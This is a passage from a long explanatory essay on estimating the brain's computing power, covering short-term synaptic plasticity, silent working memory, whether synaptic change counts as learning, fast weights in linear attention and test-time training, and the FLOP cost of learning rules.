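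Even then, u and x don't need long-term storage. Without the random element, a program could recalculate both from the last few seconds of spikes. Short-term plasticity is therefore compatible with Izhikevich's trick of regenerating synapses from a seed.

### Filtering and gain control

A synapse with these properties responds to the rate of spikes as well as to their number. When spikes arrive steadily, the facilitating synapse in the example releases about 19% of its supply per spike at 1 spike per second, 55% at 13 and 18% at 100. It releases less at low rates because the calcium clears before the next spike, and less at very high rates because the supply runs out. The depressing synapse transmits slow trains best, releasing 39% per spike at 1 spike per second and 1% at 100. An axon with both types of synapse therefore sends different parts of one message to different cells, which is why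 Abbott and Regehr describe synapses as filters.

Depression also adjusts the gain, or how strongly a neuron responds to a given change in its input. The synapse in the example cannot release neurotransmitter faster than it replaces it, which limits it to about 1.33 full supplies per second. If the firing rate rises from 10 to 100 spikes per second and stays there, release increases only from 1.10 to 1.32 supplies per second. A sudden rise has a larger effect at first, because the supply is still at its old level for the first few spikes. During those spikes, the current grows roughly in proportion to the rate, so it nearly doubles whether the rate jumps from 10 to 20 spikes per second or from 50 to 100. Larry Abbott and colleagues argued in *Synaptic Depression and Cortical Gain Control* (1997) that this lets a neuron detect changes in inputs that fire slowly while others fire fast.

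### A memory held without firing

People can keep a few things in mind for some seconds, an ability that psychologists call working memory. Since the 1970s most neuroscientists have attributed it to neurons that keep firing after the stimulus has gone. Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Tsodyks proposed an alternative in *Synaptic Theory of Working Memory* (2008), in which facilitation stores the item:

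1. The item excites a group of neurons that already have strong connections with one another, and their firing raises u at their outgoing synapses.
2. The group goes quiet. The supply of neurotransmitter recovers with a time constant of 0.2 seconds, but u decays much more slowly, with a time constant of 1.5 seconds.
3. A weak input reaches every neuron in the network equally. Only the group with the strengthened synapses responds with a burst.
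4. The burst makes the item available to the rest of the brain and raises u again.

Without another burst, such a trace would mostly fade within about two seconds in the facilitating synapse of the worked example. Half a second after the fifth spike, a new spike would release 0.37 of the supply, compared with 0.15 in a rested synapse. After two seconds, it would release 0.18. Occasional bursts could maintain the memory with far fewer spikes, and so less energy, than continuous firing.

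The theory also suggests why most people can hold only about four items in working memory. Mi, Katkov and Tsodyks, in *Synaptic Correlates of Working Memory Capacity*, calculated that the number of items scales with the time synapses take to recover from depression, relative to how long a synaptic current lasts. In the model, the groups of neurons burst in turn, and each has to burst again before its trace fades.

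A rise in u marks the neurons that fired recently, but it strengthens all of a neuron's outgoing synapses, whatever their targets. The network can therefore hold an item only if earlier learning has already formed a group of neurons for it. Other models can store new combinations because they use a rapid change that occurs only at synapses where the sending and receiving neurons fire together.

### Looking for silent memories in people

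Silent storage is hard to test because most recordings detect only activity. The usual tool is a decoder, a statistical program trained to identify the item a person has in mind from brain recordings. If the decoder fails during the delay although the person still remembers the item, the memory may be silent, or the recording may be too poor. Wolff, Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography*, introduced a way to distinguish these possibilities. They flashed an irrelevant, high-contrast image while people remembered the angle of a striped pattern, then looked for traces of that angle in the brain's response, a method they compared to echolocation. In 2017 the same group reported that a flash could reveal an item that people were not attending to but would need later, though not items they could forget.

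Nathan Rose and colleagues had found something similar in 2016. Their participants memorised two items, such as a face and a word, and a cue told them which one would be tested first. The decoder's evidence for the other item fell to baseline. A single magnetic pulse through the skull briefly restored that evidence, but a pulse later in the trial, when the person no longer needed the item, did not. Fulvio and Postle (2020), in *Cognitive Control, Not Time, Determines the Status of Items in Working Memory*, noticed that the unneeded items had also spent longer in memory. They concluded that people's control over what to keep, rather than the time elapsed, determined whether a pulse could restore an item.

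Reanalysis has considerably weakened the evidence from flashes. Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active*, decoded the supposedly silent items throughout the delay in the 2017 data. They used alpha power, the strength of brain waves at roughly 8 to 13 cycles per second, instead of the raw voltage used in the original analysis. The items could also be decoded from voltage in sessions with good decoding early in the delay. The flash also made responses less variable from trial to trial, whereas a simulation of silent storage predicted more variability, because a fading trace sets off a burst on only some trials. Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2022), in *Correction*, withdrew a further comparison of how the good and poor sessions responded to the flash, but the alpha result does not depend on it.

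Researchers disagree about what alpha waves reveal. *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance* (2026) argues that they prioritize memories rather than maintain them. If so, decoding an item from alpha power might show that the brain has marked the item for later use, while the item itself could be stored elsewhere. Researchers also disagree about the flashes, which might disturb the particular network that holds an item or just make an existing signal easier to read. Karabay, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout*, found a better readout when the flash shared an irrelevant feature with the remembered stimulus. A general reduction in noise would not obviously depend on such a match, but the match could improve the readout from a network that was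 active all along as much as from a silent one.

Barbosa and colleagues thought the magnetic pulses were better evidence for silent storage because, unlike flashes, they increased variability and affected people's performance. However, small differences in the position of the coil could also have increased the variability. Fulvio and Postle (2026), in *Effects of TMS on the Decoding and Electrophysiology of Priority*, repeated the procedure with 12 people and again recovered the item waiting for a later test. But this time the unneeded item also became decodable, slightly later, when the pulse's direct effects were no longer visible in the recording. Fulvio and Postle suspect that the pulse disrupts whatever marks an item as low priority. Several other studies have found an active trace of the waiting item, sometimes as a reversed version of the pattern for the item in use, so the pulse may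 have been acting on memories that were never silent.

### Gaps in the firing of monkeys' neurons

Recordings from individual neurons can show more directly whether the firing stops. In *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* (Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues, 2024), three monkeys had to remember for about 1.5 seconds which of eight places on a screen had just lit up. In each of 25 sessions, a probe recorded several hundred neurons or small clusters of neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is active during working memory.

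When Panichello and colleagues averaged over many trials, the neurons appeared to encode the location throughout the delay. On single trials, the encoding was intermittent, with "on" states lasting 192 milliseconds on average and "off" states 146. The location accounted for 8.2% of the variation in firing rates during on states but only 0.7% during off states, when the neurons returned to their background firing rate. A decoder trained only on off states did not perform reliably above chance, so the neurons had apparently not switched to a second code.

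Panichello and colleagues then looked for pairs of neurons in which one tended to fire within 10 milliseconds of the other, as it might if a synapse connected them. About 1.4% of pairs qualified, and which ones did depended on the remembered location, even during off states. The neurons still fired during these states, which were "off" in the sense of being uninformative. The dependence on location fits the idea that temporarily strengthened synapses held the memory. The evidence is indirect, because neurons can also fire together when they share an input, and such pairs can be measured only when neurons spike.

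In *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether neurons fall silent together during the memory delay, using 2,297 single neurons recorded from two monkeys over 13 sessions. They took groups of at least five neurons that preferred the same location and measured the longest gaps in each group's combined firing. If the neurons fell silent together, these gaps should have been longer than in a shuffled version of the data that mixed spikes from different trials. The gaps were not longer, and the neurons spread their spikes over the delay more evenly than chance would predict.

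Mozumder and colleagues did find off states in the information, during which the neurons' preference for particular locations fell by about 78%. These states were associated with errors. In separate sessions, they also recorded from the posterior parietal cortex, further back in the brain. The preferences of parietal neurons weakened by only about 30% during prefrontal off states, so parietal firing could have carried the memory across many of the gaps. Facilitation could have done so too, because with a time constant of 750 milliseconds, u loses only 18% of its value in 146 milliseconds. Mozumder and colleagues accept that synapses may help in this way, though less effectively than continued firing.

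Simulations add some support. Neuroscience News' *Holding Information in Mind May Mean Storing It Among Synapses* reports that MIT researchers trained artificial networks on a working-memory task, some with short-term plasticity and some without. Both kinds held the information, but only those with plasticity produced activity like that of real brains. Together, the experiments make it plausible that synapses bridge gaps of a fraction of a second. There is much less evidence that they hold a memory for several seconds while no neuron carries it in its firing.

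### Does a one-second change count as learning?

Carlsmith lists short-term plasticity under learning, but notes that it is fast and may contribute to working memory, which many tasks need. Whether it belongs under running or learning might depend on how long the change lasts, whether it improves later performance, and whether it alters the system's stored settings.

Duration looks like the simplest criterion, but it does not reliably separate running from learning. A cut-off at one minute would classify nearly all short-term plasticity as running. But after a long, fast burst of spikes, leftover calcium can strengthen a synapse for several minutes by much the same process as ordinary facilitation, and it would be odd to call the longer version learning. Someone who keeps repeating a phone number may also remember it for ten minutes by renewing traces that each last a second or two. Duration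 works no better for computers. A counter can stay in a running server's memory for months, whereas the value of a weight may last less than a second during training before the next adjustment replaces it.

Defining learning as improvement seems closer to what people mean by the word, but the definition includes too much. Synaptic depression helps a neuron respond to its next input, just as a widening pupil helps a person see in the dark, and neither is learning in the usual sense. The definition also excludes some real learning, such as acquiring a phobia or a false belief.

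A leftover trace can do harm as well. *History bias and its perturbation of the stimulus representation* (2026) reports recordings from the prefrontal cortex of macaques whose judgements were affected by a stimulus from the previous trial. Activity related to the old stimulus was present before the new trial's first stimulus, dropped to chance when that stimulus appeared, and returned towards the end of its presentation. The trace may have persisted without activity in between, though other brain areas could have kept it active. When successive trials are unrelated, such a trace can only add error. A criterion for learning based on improvement would exclude it, although it is a record of experience that influences later behaviour.

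The best criterion for separating running from learning is whether the synapse's stored settings change. In the model of Tsodyks and Markram, the settings are A, U, τd and τf, while u and x describe the synapse's current state. Spikes change u and x but not the settings, and if no more spikes arrive, u and x return to their resting values whatever happened before. By this criterion, short-term plasticity is part of running.

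This verdict depends on what the modeller counts as the weight. If "the weight" means A × u × x, the effect that a spike has, then every spike changes it. Biology also doesn't clearly separate quick changes from slow ones. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi, for example, model a synapse as a chain of linked variables that change at different speeds. *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory* (2026) mentions that short-term plasticity might provide building blocks for the molecular changes behind lasting memories.

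The settings criterion can also classify learning as running. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network on many versions of a gambling task and then froze its weights. The frozen network still worked out which of two new options paid better, because its activity retained the results of its earlier choices. It did this without changing any settings, though an animal that did the same would count as having learned.

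A compute estimate depends more on which changes a brain model needs while it performs a task. A modeller could probably hold A constant during a short conversation with little effect, but holding u and x constant would remove the gain control and possibly part of working memory. The 34 FLOP per spike therefore count toward the compute needed to run a brain model, even one that never learns anything lasting.

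### Temporary weights in AI models

AI researchers have built similar temporary changes into artificial networks. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut gave each connection a slow weight for lasting knowledge and a fast weight that decayed. Jimmy Ba, Hinton and colleagues returned to the idea in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016), partly because real synapses change at many speeds. If h is the list of activities in a layer, their rule for the table of fast weights F is:

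F → λF + η hhᵀ

The term hhᵀ strengthens the connection between every pair of units that are active together, η sets by how much, and λ sets how quickly older contributions fade. With λ = 0.95, a contribution halves in about 14 steps. Unlike u in the model of Tsodyks and Markram, a fast weight depends on both the sending and the receiving unit, so it can store new combinations of active units.

Fast weights are also present, under another name, in some language models. These models divide text into short pieces called tokens. For each token, an attention layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q. In the simplest form of linear attention, the layer compares the current query with every key so far and adds up the values in proportion to the match:

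yₜ = Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ · qₜ)

Because the query is the same in every term, it can move outside the sum:

yₜ = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) qₜ = Fₜqₜ, where Fₜ = Fₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

The layer therefore behaves exactly like a small network whose weights, F, change with each token. For example, if the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the values (3, 5) and (2, 7), then F has the rows (3, 2) and (5, 7), and the query (1, 0) retrieves (3, 5). The update is the same as the one for storing pairs of patterns in synapses. Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber set out this equivalence in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021). In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber had proposed networks that write fast weights in this way. *Kimi Linear* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a language model that uses a refined version of the update, with decay, in three of every four attention layers.

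Standard attention passes each match through an exponential, so the query cannot be factored out of the sum and a table of fixed size is not enough. The model instead stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each storing 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is about 330 kilobytes per token, or 33 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens, compared with about 140 gigabytes for the model's weights.

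The two designs show the weakness of the settings criterion. An engineer can run linear attention by keeping a list of keys and values, which looks like stored activity, or by updating F, which looks like changing weights. The outputs are the same apart from rounding, so whether any weights have changed depends on how the engineer wrote the program.

Some researchers use this ambiguity to explain in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its trained weights stay fixed. Suppose the examples are pairs of inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, and a simple linear model starts with all its weights at zero. One step of gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, gives it the weights

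W = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ

This is F again, with the inputs as keys and the outputs as values. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues built on this match in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023) and found that small attention networks trained on such problems behaved much as if they took gradient steps. The result may not carry over to full-sized language models. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi compared in-context learning with gradient descent in one such model and found that the two respond differently to the order of the examples, among other differences.

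Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google made a more general claim in *Learning without training* (2025). Let a be what an attention layer passes on for the final token when there is no context, and a′ what it passes on after the model has read some examples. The next layer multiplies this by its weights W. The effect of the examples is then the same as a change in those weights:

Wa′ = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ ÷ (a · a)

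Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms that this is exact. Adrian Goldwaser and colleagues extended the result later in 2025 to the more complicated layers of Google's Gemma models.

The equation is correct but is weak evidence that the model is learning. It holds for any two inputs to a layer, as long as *a* isn't zero, so a random change in the context would also produce a ΔW. ΔW also differs for each token, whereas training produces one set of weights for all later inputs. If a model answers new questions more accurately after reading the examples, that is better evidence that it has learned from its context, whether the change is described as one of weights or of activity.

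A company can save the cache of a long document, copy it to another machine with the same model, and reload it when someone asks another question about the document. If it deletes the cache, the model will respond as if it had never read the document. Nobody can save, copy or reload the short-term synaptic variables u and x in a brain, and the only way to clear them is to wait a few seconds.

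## Lasting synaptic change as computation or as a software update

When a person learns something that lasts for days or years, some of their synapses change in strength. An estimate of the brain's computing power can count these changes as computation or treat them as a software update.

On the update view, synaptic strengths are the closest thing the brain has to a program, and learning rewrites that program. An estimate of the compute needed to run a brain can therefore leave out learning, just as the compute needed to run an AI model excludes training. On the variable view, the brain runs one fixed algorithm for its whole life, and synaptic strengths are variables that the algorithm reads and writes. Changing them is part of running the algorithm, so the estimate has to include it.

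### Plasticity as a changing variable

Byrnes holds the variable view. In *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm*, he responds to the objection that the brain cannot be running an algorithm because it rewires itself. He replies that algorithms may do different calculations in different circumstances. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a chapter of his introduction to the safety of brain-like AI, adds that in the language of algorithms, plasticity only means that the brain's algorithm has mutable variables. The line of code a = a + 1 changes such a variable, and a video game uses mutable variables to track a player's health and inventory.

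Some of the brain's variables are about this simple. Mice that keep winning fights become more aggressive because a connection in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, strengthens with each win and so works as a counter. Rats that repeatedly run dangerously short of salt develop a greater appetite for it in a similar way.

Byrnes contrasts these counters with "learning from scratch", in which a system starts out useless and improves by adjusting a great many variables. He thinks that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns this way, including the cortex, though he is unsure how many neuroscientists agree. The genes would then supply the fixed algorithm, which consists of rules for changing connections, rules for producing outputs, the large-scale wiring and settings such as the speed of learning. The same chemical mechanism could strengthen a synapse in the fight counter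 and in the cortex, so we cannot tell from the chemistry whether a synapse is part of a counter or of a system that learns from scratch.

### A database, a spam filter and a program that edits itself

The variable view fits a database well. When a shop sells a kettle, its stock database changes a 12 to an 11. The database will now give a different answer to the same question, but nobody would call the change a software update. It is part of the work the shop bought the computer to do.

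A spam filter is less clear-cut. A simple one counts how often each word appears in spam and in wanted mail, and scores a new message by adding up a number for each word:

score = Σ log(share of spam with the word ÷ share of wanted mail with the word)

Suppose "invoice" has appeared in 10 of 100 spam messages and 20 of 100 wanted ones. The ratio of the two rates is 0.5, so the word is evidence that a message is wanted. The user then marks another 100 messages as spam, 70 of which contain "invoice". The word has now appeared in 80 of 200 spam messages, so the ratio is 2 and the word is evidence of spam. Apart from the logarithms, a message with 200 different words takes about 200 additions to score and another 200 to learn from, so learning doubles the arithmetic.

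The email provider could also do the counting on its own computers and send new counts to every user's phone overnight. That would be a software update, and the phone would do none of the arithmetic. If the phone did the counting itself, the additions would be part of its workload. The phone could end up with the same numbers either way, so the numbers alone don't determine which kind of change occurred.

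When a program edits its own code, the update view and the variable view are both correct, because the update view describes the program and the variable view describes the processor. Early stored-program computers routinely ran such programs. To add up a list of 100 numbers, a program would fetch a number, then add 1 to the address inside its own "fetch" instruction so that the next pass fetched the next number. This changed the program, but the processor was still applying the same fixed function to the contents of its memory, which included the program.

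The variable view therefore needs something in the brain to stay fixed. Byrnes proposes the rules that genes supply, whereas Brette doubts that a living brain has any fixed part. The rules can change too, because a synapse's history can affect how readily it changes later, which neuroscientists call metaplasticity. A defender of the variable view can always add another rule that governs how those rules change. But if this continues down to the laws of physics, the claim that one fixed rule is at work becomes true of any physical object, such as a rusting nail.

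Byrnes's reply answers the objection, because a system that rewires itself can still be running an algorithm, but it doesn't settle how to count the computation. The code that trains an AI model is also a fixed algorithm with weights as its variables, yet developers count training separately from running the model, which they can do because training finishes before anyone uses it. As with the spam filter, the estimate depends on whether a machine has to do the updating itself while it performs the task.

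### What learning adds to a FLOP/s estimate

Carlsmith points out that tying your shoes takes little learning once you know how, and that many tasks are over before the slower changes in the brain can have any effect. A computer model could perform such tasks with its lasting weights frozen. Damage to the hippocampus can leave people with severe amnesia unable to form new lasting memories of events, yet they can still hold a conversation. This is only partial evidence that the brain can perform such tasks without lasting changes, because these people still pick up motor skills with practice, so their brains have not stopped changing.

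But brains also learn languages and trades. An estimate that covers everything a brain can do therefore has to include learning, and Carlsmith collects several ways to quantify it.

The simplest models of learning are Hebbian rules, which change a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects. A typical rule is:

new w = w + η × a × b × m

Here a and b are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, m is a signal such as a burst of dopamine after a reward, and η sets the speed of learning. Each update takes three multiplications and one addition, consistent with Carlsmith's figure of 3 to 5 FLOP.

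Gradient descent works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Carlsmith estimates that a network learning this way uses about twice the computation of one that doesn't learn. Pearlmutter gave the same figure in Open Philanthropy's notes, because learning methods known to work in large systems have roughly that overhead. He added that general-purpose software for calculating gradients needs at worst six times as much. Neuroscientists disagree about whether brains do anything like gradient descent.

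Synapses that change easily soon lose old memories to new experiences, but synapses that resist change cannot learn. Benna and Fusi's model may avoid this tradeoff by giving each synapse a chain of linked variables that change at different speeds. Carlsmith guesses that this multiplies the computation by 2 to 30, but calls the guess very uncertain. One test with 30 extra variables per synapse took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

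Other learning methods seem less likely in a brain. Second-order methods also use the curvature of the error, which takes far more computation as a network grows. Paul Christiano thought it extremely implausible that the brain uses one. Another approach is to make random changes and keep those that lead to reward. It needs less computation per step than gradient descent but many more attempts, and the neuroscientist Blake Richards thinks people learn from too little data to be using this approach.

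Carlsmith also considers how much energy learning could use. By Lennie's figures, maintaining the resting voltage of neurons uses 28% of the cortex's energy, spikes use 13%, and restoring the ions that spikes displace uses another 13%. That leaves 46% for learning and everything else, including 10% for the resting voltage of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. If arithmetic were proportional to energy, adding learning would less than double the total arithmetic. Carlsmith acknowledges that this assumption is weak, because a process that uses very little energy can still take an enormous amount of arithmetic to model.

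The table applies these figures to a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, each receiving one spike per second, in a model that uses one FLOP per spike when it isn't learning. The table also assumes one Hebbian update per spike.

| Treatment of learning | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Left out, as on the update view | 10¹⁴ |
| Gradient descent, at twice the static network | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Hebbian rule, 3 to 5 FLOP per spike | 4 to 6 × 10¹⁴ |
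| Sarpeshkar's allowance of at least 10 FLOP per spike | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ or more |
| Benna and Fusi's synapse, at 2 to 30 times | 2 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hebbian rule, applied every millisecond | 3 to 5 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith budgets 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse for learning, the same range he uses for transmitting the spike. Whether learning counts as computation therefore matters most when the rest of the model is simple. Adding 10 FLOP for learning to a one-FLOP synapse multiplies the estimate by 11, whereas adding 100 to a 100-FLOP synapse only doubles it. Even a factor of 11 is small beside the factor of ten thousand between the ends of Carlsmith's overall range.

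### Why training takes three times the arithmetic of running

AI developers usually count 2 FLOP per weight to run a network on one input (the forward pass) and 6 to train it on one. The ratio is three because training adds a backward pass made up of two calculations, each taking about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Carlsmith's factor of two comes from the idea that the whole backward pass takes only about as much computation as the forward pass.

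For a layer with weights W, input x and output y, the steps are:

1. The forward pass calculates y = Wx. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP.
2. The layer above sends back δ, a list of numbers that describe how the error would change if each output changed. To pass the error on to the layer below, the program calculates Wᵀδ, which uses every weight again and takes another 2 FLOP per weight.
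3. The program then changes the weights themselves: W → W − (ηδ)xᵀ. This takes one multiplication and one subtraction per weight, or 2 more FLOP.

The total is 6 FLOP per weight. In practice, developers add up the changes from many inputs before applying them, but each input still takes about 6 FLOP per weight.

The ratio would also be different in a network of spiking neurons. Because spikes are all-or-nothing, the forward pass and the weight change each need only one addition. The error is still a graded number, so passing it back takes 2 FLOP. If the network did all of this once per spike, it would use 1 FLOP to run and 4 to run and learn. Brains may also use simpler learning rules that don't send a separate error to every neuron, which would eliminate most of step 2.

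### Updating every synapse every millisecond

The last row of the table is about a thousand times higher than the Hebbian row above it because it counts time steps instead of spikes. Carlsmith considers this the most obvious way to get a much higher figure.

One argument against such a figure is that lasting changes happen slowly. A synapse that becomes permanently stronger may have to build new receptors, and it would store memories poorly if it changed a thousand times a second. New synapses grow even more slowly. In adult mice, 3 to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit, disappeared over two weeks, and a similar share formed. If human synapses changed at 5% every two weeks, a brain with 10¹⁴ of them would replace about 4 million per second. Even if modelling each replacement took a million FLOP, the total would be only 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

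A slow change in a synapse can still depend on fast calculations. In a three-factor rule, a synapse strengthens if both its neurons were active and dopamine arrived within about three seconds. The synapse needs some kind of flag to record that activity, and may have to reset the flag with every spike. Marblestone suggested in Open Philanthropy's notes that setting such flags could take more computation than changing the weights. But he expected both three-factor rules and methods like gradient descent to stay within a factor of 10 to 100 of one FLOP per spike. If a flag fades at a steady rate, a program doesn't have to update it between spikes, as with short-term plasticity.

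The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain might adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, which could raise the estimate because the brain has far more channels than synapses. If simulating every neuron required the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain, tripling that for gradient descent would give 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But a neuron probably doesn't set each channel separately. Channels of the same type on the same stretch of membrane do the same job, so a model could store how many there are and adjust that one number. Carlsmith also thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than most tasks require.

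Neither route can be ruled out, because nobody knows how the brain learns. Carlsmith does not think this ignorance is itself a reason to expect a high figure. He gives a probability of about 20% that a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse would need between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP/s. One of his reasons is that important changes might occur at synapses every millisecond.

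### Newer plasticity rules

Many classic rules of synaptic plasticity depend on the neurons at both ends of a synapse being active within milliseconds of each other. Behavioural-timescale plasticity, which researchers discovered in the hippocampus of mice, works over seconds and can store information after a single experience. It helps create place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular location. A plateau potential triggers this plasticity. The potential is a rise in the voltage of a neuron's dendrites that lasts a few tenths of a second and follows input from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region.

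Wu and Maass (2025), in *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)*, summarize its effects. Weak synapses grow stronger if their input arrived between 3 seconds before the plateau began and 2 seconds after. Strong synapses weaken if their input arrived from 6 to 3 seconds before, or from 2 to 4 seconds after. The receiving neuron does not have to fire. According to *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, the rule is stable because a synapse that becomes too strong starts to weaken. Most Hebbian rules need a separate mechanism to prevent runaway growth.

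Wu and Maass found that a simple rule reproduces the main effects. Each synapse is either on (1) or off (0). If its input was active within the ten-second window around a plateau, the synapse switches state with probability one half. In simulations, a network with this rule stored each pattern after a single presentation and recalled it from incomplete versions. One-bit weights would need only an eighth of the memory of one-byte weights, but nobody knows whether real synapses in this region have only two strengths.

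An earlier, more detailed model, described in *Rapid memory encoding in a recurrent network model*, uses continuous weights. Activity at a synapse leaves a fading trace, and a plateau produces a second signal. The program multiplies the two and feeds the product into one curve for strengthening and another for weakening. Calculating both curves and applying the result takes roughly 40 FLOP per synapse per time step, if each exponential counts as 10 FLOP.

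The cost then depends on how often plateaus occur. *Mechanisms of experience-dependent place-cell referencing in hippocampal area CA1* reports that they became more frequent after researchers moved a reward, rising from 0.003 to 0.15 per 100 spikes. For a neuron that fires once a second, this means a rise from one plateau every nine hours or so to one every 11 minutes. If its synapses also receive one spike per second and the program runs the rule for ten seconds around each plateau, the cost in FLOP per spike through synapse is:

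| Model | Plateau every 9 hours | Plateau every 11 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| On-off rule, about 10 FLOP per plateau | 0.0003 | 0.015 |
| Detailed model, steps of 100 milliseconds | 0.12 | 6 |
| Detailed model, steps of 1 millisecond | 12 | 600 |

Only the last entry exceeds Carlsmith's budget, and a process that unfolds over seconds is unlikely to need millisecond steps. So a rule that surprised neuroscientists need not raise the estimate much, and may take less compute than the Hebbian rule it replaces. These figures apply to one part of the hippocampus. According to *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology*, a 2026 overview, it is still unknown whether the cortex uses the same mechanism.

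In another recent study, William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama tracked individual synapses in mice while the animals learned a new behaviour. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* reports that synapses in different regions of the same neuron changed according to different rules. This complicates modelling more than it increases the computation required. If half of a neuron's synapses use a rule that takes 5 FLOP and the other half use one that takes 20, the average is 12.5 FLOP per synapse, because each synapse runs only its own rule. The program must also store which rule applies where, but one label could cover a whole dendritic branch.

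The different rules might be versions of a single mechanism. *The calcitron* describes a simple model neuron in which the amount of calcium at a synapse determines whether it strengthens or weakens. With different settings, the same model reproduces many learning rules, including a simplified form of behavioural-timescale plasticity. A brain model might need only one formula, with a few settings for each region, which would fit the variable view.

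### AI models that learn in use

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) calls language models "largely static" after deployment and compares them to people with amnesia who remember the distant past and the present moment but store nothing new. Several research systems from 2025 and 2026 instead change their weights as they work.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a language model that keeps training on the text it reads:

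1. The model reads about 1,000 tokens and tries to predict each one from those before it.
2. The program compares the predictions with the actual tokens and calculates how to change the weights to reduce the errors.
3. It changes some of the weights in the last quarter of the model's blocks (groups of layers) and leaves the rest alone.
4. The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with its new weights.

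Attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens, so the model can retain anything older only in its weights. The developers chose the starting weights by training the model to predict well after these updates. They also gave each updated block an extra fixed layer to protect what the model had learned before.

With 3 billion weights and a text of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted the text slightly better than one with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster. But it was bad at recalling exact details. It found a passkey hidden in a text of that length 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. Tandon and colleagues compare the model to a student who remembers the ideas in a lecture but has forgotten the lecturer's first word.

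Learning while reading increases the model's arithmetic by no more than about half, leaving attention aside. Running the model takes 2 FLOP per weight for each token. A backward pass through the whole model would add 4, but this one covers only a quarter of the blocks, so it adds at most 1. The increase is smaller than the doubling in Carlsmith's estimate for a brain because most of the model's weights don't learn.

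*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) presents a method with a single round of learning. The program uses the user's prompt to calculate a change to some of the weights, applies it, and then generates the answer. The model learns during use, but it still learns before it answers, so a small version of the usual division between training and running remains.

Behrouz and colleagues want to remove the division. They observe that an ordinary language model's attention layers adapt to every token, while its other layers never change after training. Their design, Hope, includes layers that update at a range of speeds. The fast layers soon forget, while the slow ones retain knowledge for longer. Behrouz and colleagues also describe the original training as a form of in-context learning, with the whole training set as the context, which amounts to applying the variable view to AI.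 They report promising results on tasks such as learning a new language.

Part of Hope also changes how it learns. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the design to images, explains that this part links five memories. Some store content or help retrieve it, while others set how fast the model learns and how long it retains things. The content and the learning rule can therefore change together, as in a program that edits its own code. The programmers still decide how the memories update one another, so Hope has the fixed part that Brette cannot find in a brain.

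Models that change their weights while they run weaken one of the contrasts between AI and brains. The compute used to run such a model includes learning, and training and running are no longer separate periods. In Tandon and colleagues' method, however, the changes last for only one document, and the next document starts from the original weights. Even if a model learned continuously for years, engineers could still copy its weights or switch the learning off, which nobody can do with a brain.

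Learning during use does give AI one of the brain's disadvantages. A GPU normally shares weights among hundreds of users, but it cannot share the changed ones, because weights adapted to one person's document are useless for anyone else's. In a version of Tandon and colleagues' model with 760 million weights, 88 million change during use. At two bytes per weight, each user needs a separate 176 megabytes, which the GPU has to reread for each token it generates for that user. Storing these weights for a million users would take 176 terabytes, more than the 100 terabytes in the earlier example of a brain with one byte per synapse.

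## Knowledge tied to one brain, and comparisons with training runs

A company trains a model once and can run it on as many GPUs as it can get. What a person learns stays in the brain that learned it, so the next person has to learn it too. Any comparison between a lifetime of learning and a training run therefore depends on how many copies of the model people use.

### Settings that fit only one device

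Geoffrey Hinton coined the term "mortal computation" in his 2022 paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*. He imagined cheap chips whose connections and components differ from one chip to the next in ways nobody has measured. A learning procedure could still find good settings for each chip by trying different settings and checking whether the chip's outputs improve. The settings would depend on that chip's quirks, so they would be useless on any other chip and would be lost when the original broke.

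A device with two adjustable settings, w₁ and w₂, shows how this happens. It compares two signals and should give a positive output if the first is larger. Its wiring multiplies the signals by fixed amounts, g₁ and g₂, which vary from device to device:

output = g₁w₁x₁ + g₂w₂x₂

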